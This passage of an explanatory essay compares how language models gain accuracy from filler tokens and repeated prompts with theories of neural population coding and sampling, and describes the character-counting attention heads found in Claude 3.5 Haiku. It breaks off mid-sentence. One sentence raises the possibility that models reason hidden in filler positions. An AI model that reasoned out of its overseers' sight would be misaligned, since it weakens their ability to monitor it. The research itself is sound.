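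Baseline accuracy alone does not explain the threshold. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both scored 20.9% on the bare problems, but five copies of the problem raised Sonnet 3.5's score by five points and did not change GPT-5.1's. If the gain followed automatically from having more positions, as it would with passive averaging by attention, it is not obvious why only one of the two models would benefit.

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) report what looks like the opposite pattern. They inserted spaces, full stops, line breaks and other characters before the final "Answer:" in models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained most, up to 12.4 points. With 64 spaces, it rose from 42.7% to 53.0% on ARC, a set of science questions, while the 32-billion-parameter model barely changed from 95%. Jang and colleagues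 take this as a sign that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity.

The two studies measured different things. Greenblatt's models had to produce a number after seeing ten solved examples. Jang and colleagues gave no examples on the multiple-choice questions and compared only the scores the model assigned to the option letters. A weak model's choice of letter can understate its ability, for example because it favours one letter regardless of the question. Anything that disrupts that bias could raise its score, and adding just 16 spaces raised SmolLM2's ARC score by more than five points. The 12.4-point figure is also inflated because it is the best result from many combinations of character and length.

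Even within their results, model size did not consistently predict whether added spaces helped. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma 3 4B did worse with every number of spaces they tried, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B gained up to 2.5 points. Prompt shift seems the likelier explanation for SmolLM2, though the evidence is thin. A control with the spaces before the question would help settle this.

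They also tested published checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score. The line breaks began to help slightly near the end, and added about one point throughout the later instruction tuning. This agrees with Greenblatt's view that models acquire the ability as they improve. In attention maps for a single question, the filler positions of Gemma 3 4B mostly attended to the original text in the same uniform way. If those positions acted as an ensemble, this would make them more likely to share errors, though one question is very little evidence.

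### Chains and sums of facts

Filler helped more with chains of facts than with mathematics. Greenblatt's multi-hop study used two-step questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. On two-step questions, a count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score nearly doubled, while Opus 4's rose only from 5% to 7%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the Gemini figures.

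Missing knowledge explains few of these failures, at least in Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly when Greenblatt asked them separately. The model also has enough layers, in principle, to follow the chain. When Greenblatt supplied a lookup table for each step in the prompt and repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 solved every two-step and three-step question and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. The model seems to have difficulty recalling a fact from its weights early and clearly enough for the next step to use it. Either repeated attempts at the recall or a recall shared across positions could help.

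A reader asked whether transformers store information redundantly and approximately. If they do, wrong answers should often be close to the right one. Greenblatt looked at Gemini 3 Pro's answers to questions that add up several facts, such as ages at death and atomic numbers, with a count to 300 as padding. With six facts, where the median answer was 288, three quarters of the model's answers were within 10 of the correct total.

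Noisy addition would produce near misses like these. But the answers were also too low on average, especially with three or four facts, and Greenblatt suggested that the model sometimes leaves a number out. Averaging would not remove a consistent error of that kind. The analysis also does not show whether filler narrows the spread of the errors, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

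Another result in the same study favours prompt shift. On sums of two facts, with no solved examples in the prompt, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7% to 84.7%. With ten solved examples and five copies, it scored 85.7%. Repeats can evidently replace examples, though Greenblatt did not know why. Examples mainly convey the kind of task and the form of the answer, so part of the 20-point gain may have little to do with extra computation.

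### Repetition as a second reading

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google Research tested the simplest form of repetition, a prompt followed by a second copy of itself. They ran seven models on ten task configurations, asking them not to reason. Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. The threshold for a win was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, that threshold would produce only about seven false results, split between wins and losses.

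The pattern of gains supports the re-reading explanation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more when the options came before the question, so that the model first processed them without knowing what they were for. The largest gain came on a purpose-built task, where the model had to name the 25th person in a list of 50 and the request came after the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length gave no improvement, so length alone was not responsible.

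A reader of Greenblatt's post worked through how this might apply to mathematics. A bag holds red and blue marbles, the chance of drawing two reds is 1/5, and the chance of drawing two blues is also 1/5. The model can't tell that the problem is symmetric, and so that there are equally many of each colour, until it reaches the second 1/5. If the problem is repeated, the model can use the symmetry when it reads the first 1/5 again, and can go on to work out that there are six marbles.

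GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku both improved in the Google tests, but neither gained reliably from repeats on Greenblatt's competition problems. A second reading probably helps most models when the order of the text makes a task hard, while only stronger models can use extra positions to calculate better. If so, the Google tests are evidence that re-reading helps, but they don't show that it explains the gains in Opus 4.5. That model improved just as much with filler that didn't repeat the problem.

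Which tokens the prompt repeats also matters. *PARTREP* selects the 15% of tokens that a model finds hardest to predict from the preceding text and appends only those. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.9% with no repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with the selected tokens. Random or easily predicted tokens helped much less on ARC. If the benefit came from an ensemble that depended only on the number of extra positions, the choice of tokens would make no difference, so this result fits re-reading better. However, the model is small and the gains are under two points.

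Models that do reason often restate the question unprompted. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three open reasoning models began 71% to 86% of their GSM8K solutions by restating the problem. Inserting a restatement into failed solutions raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models but had no effect in a base model. Hao and colleagues attribute the benefit to refocused attention. This habit of restating the question may be why repeating the prompt made little difference in the Google tests once the models could reason, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

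Repeating a word more times can also make a model less likely to predict it. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured the probability a model then assigned to that word. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. In a new sentence after the block, it typically rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 22% after three copies to 6.5% after thirty.

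Wang reports the decline in all 13 models, but the main measure compares the final value with the highest value on the same curve, so the measured decline can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 began to fall before the thirtieth copy. Repeating one word is very different from repeating a problem whose answer does not appear in it. Opus 4.5's performance on arithmetic held steady even at 40 copies.

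### What a six-point gain implies about a vote

In a toy model, a six-point gain requires little averaging. Suppose that Opus 4.5 estimates every answer with a normally distributed error and rounds to the nearest whole number. The error would have a standard deviation of 0.83 at 45.2% accuracy and 0.72 at 51.0%. The variance falls by a factor of 1.32, equivalent to averaging about 1.3 independent attempts. Averaging a hundred independent attempts would have brought accuracy close to 100%. If 300 positions each made an attempt, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.76 to produce so small a gain.

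Counting votes gives a similar result. If each attempt is right 45.2% of the time, wrong attempts never agree, and ties are broken at random, then two attempts are no better than one, and three are right 56% of the time. The observed 51% falls between the results for two and three attempts.

These figures are based on all problems being equally hard, but difficulty varies. Suppose instead that the model always solves 39.4% of the problems, never solves 49.0%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 11.6%. A single attempt then scores 45.2%. If a hundred attempts are independent on the uncertain problems, a vote among them gets nearly all of those problems right and scores 51.0%. The attempts act as a large, effective ensemble, but only on about one problem in nine. Over the whole set, they mostly succeed and fail together, with a correlation of 0.88 and an effective number of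 about 1.1.

If there were instead no vote, and filler let the model complete one more step of working on 5.8% of the problems, the scores would again be 45.2% and 51.0%, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

How accuracy grows with the number of copies is slightly more informative, because it is natural to treat each copy as one attempt. The last column of the table below assumes the same rounding model, with a constant correlation of 0.32 between copies, chosen to match the measured gain from the second copy.

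| Copies of the problem | Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, measured (%) | Illustrative ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 46 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 55 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 59 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 64 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 67 |
| 40 | 59.9 | 71 |

The measured gains stop much sooner than an ensemble's would. The second copy supplies nearly two thirds of the best gain, as expected if the model is re-reading the problem. An ensemble could still explain the results if later copies added almost nothing independent, which is possible because tokens in each copy can attend to earlier copies. Such an ensemble would be hard to distinguish from re-reading, because in both cases the model gets one or two useful extra passes over the problem and little benefit from the rest.

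### Metacognition, best-of-N or spare capacity

Greenblatt described his results as a case of "very basic" metacognition, meaning that the model chooses, somewhat flexibly, what to work on at positions whose text gives it no guidance. One reader offered an explanation that assumes less of the model. When models learn to reason in writing, they learn to look at what they have tried and then try something else. If that habit carries over to internal activations, extra positions would let the model make a few different attempts and gain slightly from keeping the best one, a "best-of-N" boost.

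Unlike a vote, best-of-N needs a way to recognise a good attempt. If two independent attempts were each right 45.2% of the time, a perfect judge choosing between them would be right 70% of the time. The actual gain is far smaller, so either the second attempt seldom succeeds where the first failed, or the model is poor at telling which attempt to keep.

Another reader thought the model was simply doing more operations in parallel and saw no metacognition in that. Greenblatt replied that even parallel work requires deciding what to think about at a given token. His reply has some force if the positions divide the labour, because each position then needs its own task. One reader wondered whether the model uses positional information to assign these tasks. The reply has less force if the positions form an ensemble, because they could all run the same routine without deciding anything. The similar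 account on Redwood Research's blog is compatible with either explanation.

Greenblatt conceded that the effect might be something less interesting than metacognition and that he should have used a different word. He listed applying interpretability tools to the filler positions among the next steps he most wanted to see.

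## Pooling and sampling in the brain

Neuroscientists have measured error correlation in brains since the early 1990s. In a population code, many noisy units jointly represent one quantity. In a brain, the units are neurons, which signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Two theories describe how a group of neurons could combine their information. In one, the neurons add up evidence, and no single neuron makes a complete guess. In the other, the neurons produce many guesses, which is much closer to the hidden ensemble proposed for transformers.

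### Pairs of motion-sensitive neurons

The middle temporal area (MT) is part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Each MT neuron fires most when something moves in its preferred direction, and less the further the motion is from that direction. Its spike count also varies when a monkey sees the same movement again, so one count from one neuron is an unreliable guide to the direction of motion.

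In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) asked why single neurons often detect weak signals about as well as the trained monkey does. If the noise in its many neurons were independent, averaging their responses should let the monkey far outperform any single neuron.

To find out whether the noise was independent, the three researchers recorded two neurons at a time with a single electrode, which picks up spikes from several cells near its tip. In their 1992 conference abstract, they mention a spike sorter, which assigns each spike to the cell it came from. They showed the monkey two seconds of motion, counted the spikes from both neurons, and repeated this many times. The noise correlation is the correlation between the two counts over repeats of the same stimulus. Since the stimulus doesn't change, two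 neurons that tend to fire more than usual on the same repeats share an error.

The average correlation was 0.12, which means one neuron's fluctuations account for only 1.4% of the variance in its neighbour's. Under the averaging formula, even a correlation this weak limits a pool of any size to the sensitivity of about eight independent neurons. A pool of 50 would be 2.7 times as sensitive as a single neuron, a pool of 100 would be 2.8 times as sensitive, and no pool could exceed 2.9 times.

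This explains most of the puzzle, but a monkey that averaged a hundred equally sensitive neurons should still do nearly three times as well as a single neuron. The real pool probably includes many less sensitive neurons, and the brain may add noise when it reads out the pool.

Bair, Zohary and Koch (1995), in *Correlated Neuronal Response*, tested whether the correlation came from slow drifts in both neurons' excitability over an hour of recording, perhaps caused by the electrode. They reanalysed 92 pairs from three monkeys and split each correlation into a part that lasted over many trials and a part confined to single trials. The slow part averaged only 0.01, while the fast part averaged 0.10. Correlated neurons also tended to fire within about ten milliseconds of each other, and the strength of this tendency predicted the correlation in the two-second spike counts fairly well (r = 0.71).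 Bair and colleagues concluded that shared inputs cause the neurons' shared errors.

However, a single electrode only compares close neighbours, and other recordings give much lower correlations. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) reports an average noise correlation of 0.011 in recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake monkeys. At that level, a hundred neurons are equivalent to 48 independent ones, and a pool of any size is equivalent to at most about 91. A large pool is therefore very useful at this correlation but almost pointless at the single-electrode figure, even though both are close to zero.

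### Which correlations limit a population

The average correlation between neurons does not determine how much pooling helps, because the brain need not take a plain average. To decide whether something is moving up or down, it could subtract the activity of neurons that prefer downward motion from the activity of those that prefer upward motion. This would cancel a disturbance that raises every neuron's firing equally, but not one that raises the "up" neurons and lowers the "down" neurons, because upward motion has the same effect.

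Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues turned this into a general result in 2014. Let f(s) be the list of the neurons' average responses to a stimulus s, and let f′(s) be the list of how much each response changes when s changes slightly. Noise that moves the whole population along f′(s) imitates a change in the stimulus, so no read-out can remove it. They named the resulting pattern differential correlations. As Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) restate it in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, the covariance between the neurons' noise has the form

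Σ = Σ₀ + ε·f′(s)·f′(s)ᵀ

Here Σ₀ is the rest of the noise and ε is the strength of the imitation. The linear Fisher information, I, measures how precisely the best weighted sum of the responses can estimate s, and 1/I is the variance of that estimate. If I₀ is the information the population would have without the imitating noise, then

I = I₀/(1 + ε·I₀), or equivalently 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

If I₀ grows without limit as the population grows, 1/I₀ shrinks towards zero and only ε remains. In the earlier formula for a plain average, the shared variance ρσ² is the term that remains.

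Suppose that each neuron alone can estimate the tilt of a line with an error of 10 degrees, and that shared noise makes the line seem to jitter by 1 degree. A hundred neurons reduce the error to 1.4 degrees, and ten thousand reduce it to almost exactly 1 degree, where it stays. If all these neurons respond alike, the noise correlation between any two of them is only about 0.01. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected differential correlations to be about this hard to detect, because larger, harmless correlations mask them.

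Some correlations between neurons even improve the code. Moosavi and colleagues show that a neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus can add information if it shares noise with one that does, because the read-out can use the first to subtract noise from the second. If two equally noisy neurons have a noise correlation of 0.8, and only one responds to the stimulus, using both cuts the error to 60% of the error from the responsive neuron alone.

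The harmful kind arises because the cortex has far more neurons than the sensory cells that supply it, and it processes their noise along the same pathways as their signal. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* concludes that the cortex's code must be highly redundant, because the brain cannot end up with more information than it receives. For example, a million cortical neurons that receive input from a thousand noisy receptors can average away their own noise but not the receptors' noise.

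This kind of redundancy also makes it hard to tell which neurons matter. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* uses a model in which differential correlations limit two brain areas, MSTd and VIP. The model correctly predicted that inactivating VIP would not significantly change the animals' performance. The result fits a redundant code, but it would also follow if the animals had never relied much on VIP.

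Researchers still disagree about whether differential correlations limit real populations of neurons. According to Le and Wei (2026), the emerging view is that coding is limited by shared noise along the direction in which the stimulus moves the population's activity. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of such noise in large recordings. Moosavi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from recordings of about 20,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice viewing gratings tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. The largest noise components overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. In the mouse they describe most fully, information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52. At that rate, ten times as many neurons would reduce the error to 55% of its original value, compared with 32%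 if the noise were independent and 100% if information had already reached a ceiling.

Their criticism of earlier work is useful beyond neuroscience. A curve that levels off can fit the available data well even when the true curve keeps rising. A common shortcut, discarding the dimensions in which activity varies least, also produced a false plateau when they applied it to simulated neurons with unlimited information. Their own result is an extrapolation, though, and they accept that the eye supplies only a finite amount of information. The practical disagreement is whether shared noise in the cortex sets a lower limit than the eye does.

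### Adding spikes to combine two cues

In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed the theory of probabilistic population codes, in which a population of neurons represents both a quantity's most likely value and its uncertainty. Echeveste and Lengyel write in *The Redemption of Noise* that this theory made neural variability a vital part of the code rather than a nuisance.

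For example, someone who hears and sees a bird in a tree has two cues to its direction, s. Each cue gives a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed spikes for each possible value of s. If the noise in the two cues is independent, the right way to combine them is to multiply their likelihoods. Ma and colleagues showed that neurons can do this by adding spike counts.

Suppose neuron i fires f_i(s) spikes on average, and its actual count r_i follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model of events that occur independently at a given rate. The logarithm of the likelihood of the whole set of counts is then

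log L(s) = Σ r_i·log f_i(s) − Σ f_i(s) + constant

If the neurons' preferred directions cover the range evenly, Σ f_i(s) is nearly the same for every s and drops out. What remains is a weighted sum of the spike counts. Let a second population have the same preferences, and let a_i and b_i be the counts for hearing and sight. Multiplying likelihoods means adding their logarithms, which gives

log L_a(s) + log L_b(s) = Σ (a_i + b_i)·log f_i(s) + constant

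A third population can therefore combine the cues optimally by adding the two spike counts for each preferred direction. It needs no separate estimate of each cue's reliability, because a more reliable cue produces more spikes and so has more influence.

With bell-shaped (Gaussian) response curves, the arithmetic is simple. Each spike acts as a vote for the preferred direction of the neuron that fired it. The estimate is the average of the votes, and its variance is the squared width of the curve divided by the number of spikes. Let the width be 10 degrees:

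| Population | Spikes | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 30 | 10.0° | 1.8° |
| Hearing | 10 | 14.0° | 3.2° |
| Sum | 40 | 11.0° | 1.6° |

The textbook method, weighting the two estimates by their precision, also gives 11 degrees with a typical error of 1.6 degrees. The theory works for a broader family of noise distributions than Poisson, as long as the logarithm of the likelihood is a weighted sum of the counts.

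The gain in precision depends on the two cues having separate noise. If the second population just copied the 30 spikes from sight, the sum would contain 60 spikes, which would imply an error of 1.3 degrees, but the true error would still be 1.8 degrees. Pooling copies does not make the estimate worse, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

A probabilistic population code averages out noise, but it is not an ensemble of attempts in the sense of the hidden-ensemble hypothesis. A neuron that fires three spikes supplies a little evidence for some directions over others, and only the population as a whole gives an estimate of where the bird is.

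### Activity as draws from a distribution

The second theory comes closer to an ensemble. After seeing an image, an ideal observer would hold a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible interpretation given the image and prior knowledge. Calculating a posterior exactly is usually impractical, so statisticians often approximate it by drawing many random samples, in which likelier interpretations come up more often. In *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2003) suggested that neurons do the same. A neuron's firing rate at a given moment would represent one plausible value of some feature in the scene, such as the strength of an edge, and fluctuations in the rate would represent uncertainty about that value.

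Hoyer and Hyvärinen tested whether samples from a posterior distribution could resemble ordinary neural noise. They built a simple statistical model of natural images and drew 1,000 samples from the posterior for each of 50 image patches. The variance of each model neuron rose with its average response and seemed not to depend on which patch had produced that average. Real neurons show the same pattern, which researchers had usually treated as a sign of meaningless noise. The exact relationship between variance and mean did not match the physiological data, a mismatch they attributed to the model's simplicity. Their result shows that the brain could be sampling, but not that it is likely to be.

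Orbán and colleagues tested the idea more strongly in V1. They set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and fitted only three to neural recordings. A faint image provides little information about its contents, so the posterior is wide and activity should vary a lot, becoming steadier as contrast increases. Rotating a pattern should change the neurons' average responses but not their relative variability, since the new angle is no more uncertain than the old one. Recordings from cats and monkeys broadly matched both predictions.

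When an animal views a blank screen, its eyes provide no evidence about a scene, so the posterior is just the brain's prior expectation of what scenes contain. Spontaneous activity should then resemble the average activity during natural scenes, to which the brain has adapted. In awake ferrets it did, and it was less like the activity evoked by gratings or blocks of random noise. Orbán and colleagues did not show that the animals used this variability to make decisions, so another process could still produce the same statistics.

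More draws give a better estimate, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect. Let the posterior have variance σ², and suppose it is well calibrated, so that the true value behaves like one more draw from it. The average of k independent draws then misses the true value with an expected squared error of

σ² + σ²/k

More draws reduce the second term, which is sampling noise, but not the first, which is real uncertainty about the world. With a single draw, the typical error is only 41% larger than that of the best possible estimate, and with ten draws it is 5% larger.

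The averaging formula gives the same limit. Each draw has an error variance of 2σ², half of which it shares with every other draw from the same posterior. The error correlation is therefore 0.5, so the effective number of attempts cannot exceed two. An ideal sampler would get most of its possible gain from very few draws, even if it had enough neurons or time for many more.

### Draws over time and draws in parallel

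Hoyer and Hyvärinen distinguished two ways of sampling. In the first, a single neuron represents a feature, and its firing rate changes over time to give successive samples. In the second, a pool of identical neurons represents the feature, and each independently produces a sample at the same moment.

Sampling over time needs fewer neurons than pooling, but it is slower because the draws arrive one after another, while pools make them all available at once. Sampling over time also deals more easily with features that depend on each other. For instance, a line drawing of a cube can look as if either of two faces is in front. If each edge has its own neuron representing its depth, the pattern of activity at any instant can represent one consistent cube. With pools, the brain must also keep track of which draw in one pool belongs with which draw in another.

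People who look at the cube see one interpretation, then the other, but not both together. Many neurons in higher visual areas change their firing when the animal's perception changes. When one interpretation is slightly more natural, it lasts longer, as it should if the brain is sampling from a distribution with two peaks. Hoyer and Hyvärinen count the alternation as weak evidence that the brain samples over time rather than in parallel, because they expect that a brain that represented both interpretations at once should be able to keep both in mind. However, an earlier stage might still sample in parallel and feed a later stage that settles on one interpretation.

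The number of draws that fit into a glance depends on what counts as a draw. Orbán and colleagues treat a neuron's membrane potential, the voltage that rises and falls between spikes, as the sampled value. It changes enough to count as a new draw about every 20 milliseconds, so 200 milliseconds would allow about ten. Spike counts give an independent draw only every few hundred milliseconds. Orbán and colleagues add that if many neurons code for the same feature, one pattern of activity can contain several draws, which makes sampling faster than a single neuron's speed would suggest.

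The draws can even share neurons. A single population can run several sampling processes at once, each represented along its own direction in the space of neural activity. A different weighted sum of the same neurons' activity recovers each process. Looking at single neurons would then reveal little about how many draws the population held.

All of this needs a source of variation. In *Neural sampling in a balanced spiking network with internally generated variability*, Yang, Zhang and Doiron (2025) note that existing models often just add randomness to spike firing, and that the biological source of this variation remains unknown. They propose that back-and-forth connections between neurons generate suitable variability within the circuit.

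### Guessing the same quantity twice

If people answer questions by drawing from a distribution, a second guess from the same person should add new information. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, half the participants immediately and the other half three weeks later.

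In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. This is consistent with each guess reflecting part of a wider range of possibilities that the person considers plausible. If the first guess had already used everything the person knew and the second had only added noise, the average would have been less accurate than the first guess.

Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, while a guess three weeks later gave about a third. The immediate guesses presumably shared more of the first guess's error, because people still remembered their first answer and the reasons for it. The experiment does not establish that the brain draws random samples, because people may have recalled different facts on the two occasions, which would also give partly independent guesses.

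A later paper, *One and Done? Optimal Decisions From Very Few Samples* (2014), by Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, examines how many draws a person should take. If each draw takes time, quick and slightly worse decisions can earn more in the long run than slow, careful ones.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two answers, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Always picking the likelier answer is right 75% of the time. Choosing according to a single draw is right 67% of the time, and a majority vote among three draws is right 70% of the time. Three draws take three times as long as one and raise accuracy by three percentage points. If every right answer earns the same reward, three draws earn more per minute than one only if the rest of the decision takes longer than 39 draws.

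This argument is about what would be sensible, and people may decide quickly for other reasons. But it does remove the objection that a brain could not collect enough draws in the time it has. It also weakens the case for drawing in parallel, since the third or tenth draw adds so little.

### The dispute between the theories

Neural variability is useful in both theories, but it means different things in each. In an influential 2010 review, Fiser and colleagues compared the two and favoured sampling. They argued that population codes need far too many neurons to represent a distribution with several peaks over many features, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added feature. A sampling code needs only enough neurons to represent each feature, but it needs more time.

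| | Probabilistic population code | Sampling over time | Sampling in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of one neuron | Evidence for some values over others | A series of possible values | One possible value |
| Sign of high uncertainty | Few spikes | Activity that varies widely between moments | Activity that differs widely within the pool |
| Main cost of greater accuracy | More neurons | More time | More neurons |

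Orbán and colleagues argue that the evidence from V1 settles the question in favour of sampling. In the usual population code, the variance of a neuron's spike count stays in fixed proportion to its mean. They compared conditions in which the means matched and found that higher contrast still reduced the variance, which such a code cannot produce. The finding counts against the simplest population codes in V1, but it doesn't show whether later areas use the same code.

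*How does the brain compute with probabilities? (2024)* is a collaboration between supporters of competing theories. It adds a third family, distributed distributional codes, in which each neuron's activity represents the average of some fixed function over the distribution. For example, one neuron might represent the average position and another the average squared position. All three families have some experimental support. The collaborators also re-examined whether findings that supporters had offered as evidence for one theory could be explained by the others.

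Probabilistic population codes and sampling may be less opposed than they seem, because the same neurons can fit both. Suppose neurons in V1 draw samples of how strongly small edges contribute to an image. Adding up the draws gives a rough reconstruction of the image. A later area that needs the overall tilt can compare this reconstruction with what each tilt would look like. If the noise in the image is Gaussian, the log likelihood of each tilt is a weighted sum of the draws, as a probabilistic population code requires, plus a term that doesn't depend on them. The same neurons therefore sample the strengths of small edges and encode the overall tilt.

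A network can also use the two codes in sequence, sampling while it forms an interpretation and then converting the samples into a population code from which it can read a decision immediately. This keeps the flexibility of sampling without making every later stage wait for more samples.

### What carries over to a transformer

The comparison with filler tokens is only an analogy, but three features of the brain have fairly direct counterparts in a transformer. Many positions could work on a question, they all depend on the same question, and the answer position can pool their results through attention. An early misreading of the question would therefore resemble noise from the eye, because later copies would all contain it and averaging them would not remove it. Small gains are also compatible with sampling. In the earlier toy model of Claude Opus 4.5, filler reduced the error variance by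 a factor of 1.32. Averaging two draws from a well-calibrated posterior would reduce it by a factor of 1.33, though the close match is probably a coincidence. Averaging three hundred draws would reduce it by a factor of just under 2.

The analogy is weakest in what makes the attempts differ. Neurons have different connections, and their activity varies even when the stimulus stays the same. Filler positions all use the same weights, and running the same prompt again produces essentially the same activations. They resemble Hoyer and Hyvärinen's pool of identical neurons, but without the independent randomness that gives each neuron its own sample. Physiologists got their figure of 0.12 by repeating a stimulus, but repeating a prompt would not show how errors correlate in a transformer. A closer equivalent would be to change details of the prompt that should not affect the answer.

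## Several imperfect estimates inside one token position

Unlike filler positions, the attention heads at a single position have different weights, so they can make different errors about the same quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how the model predicts line breaks. Each head gives a coarse estimate, and their sum is precise over a wider range than any single estimate.

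### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines end. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it must count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, so that word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

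The researchers tested Haiku on prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

They then split the model's activations into features, which are directions that each represent a property of the text. Ten features track the character count, and their ranges overlap. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to counts of about 45 to 65. Two are usually active at once, and their relative strength indicates the count more precisely than either does alone. As the count rises from 1 to 150, the average activation follows a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation.

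The curve is a compromise that keeps distant counts apart in few dimensions but gives neighbouring counts similar representations. A straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to recover the count after the second layer. Its typical error was about five characters.

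Five heads in the first layer make the initial estimate. Each attends to the last line break at first, then switches to spreading its attention over recent tokens, at a distance from the break that differs from head to head. One head switches after about four tokens and then attends to the previous four to eight. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the line break, it adds evidence for a count near 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the break is more than about twelve tokens back, the head adds evidence for a count near 12 × 4 = 48. It also adjusts for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

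A head like this mostly just sorts tokens into early and late. But the other heads switch at different points, so the sum of all five follows the count along the whole line. Together they account for 93% of the variance in the count. Eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%, which reduces the typical error by about a third. The second-layer heads also take the first layer's estimate as input, so part of this gain comes from refining an existing estimate rather than from pooling separate ones.

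Later heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. Each of these heads rotates the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width so that the two match best when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. A single head's output is ambiguous because it is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of their outputs distinguishes all these distances.

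The gain from combining these heads comes from differences that training built into their weights, not from averaging out noise. Three copies of the first head would confuse 5 with 17 as badly as one does. The heads are somewhere between an ensemble and a division of labour, because they all estimate the same distance but each is informative over its own part of the range.

### Interventions and a comparison with place cells

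Gurnee and colleagues changed the combined estimate and confirmed that the model uses it. When they deleted the directions that carry the character count, predictions became much worse where a line break came next and barely changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts. Changing only six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. The same kind of replacement worked on the estimate of characters remaining.

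These experiments altered the sum, not the contributions of single heads. The evidence about single heads comes mainly from their weights and outputs, with some support from an illusion the researchers constructed. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where a line count might restart. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. A few caused serious disruption, and most of those were code symbols or separators, such as ">>" and "||". Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to change the prediction more. A misleading cue can therefore cause errors in several heads at once, so their errors are not independent.

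Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten counting features with place cells, mammalian neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. They compare the features for characters remaining with boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. The features' ranges also widen at higher counts, much as the brain represents large numbers less precisely than small ones. The researchers describe these parallels as suggestive but imperfect, and do not claim that the "@@" effect works like a human visual illusion. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty about its count, which is central to theories of population codes in the brain.

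T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models, and similar features in the models it checked for them. A simple probe accounted for 87% of the variance in the count in Gemma 2 9B but only 36% in GPT-2. T-Tech measured correlations and did not trace the attention heads, so the evidence that heads combine coarse estimates of line position comes only from Haiku.

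### Interference as a source of error

Some of the counting heads' error comes from the rule of thumb that a token is four characters long, which isn't true of every token. Superposition is a more general source of error. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that networks represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

Let each feature k have a direction f_k of length 1 and a strength a_k. The activation x is the sum of all the a_k·f_k. A component that reads feature i by projecting x onto f_i gets

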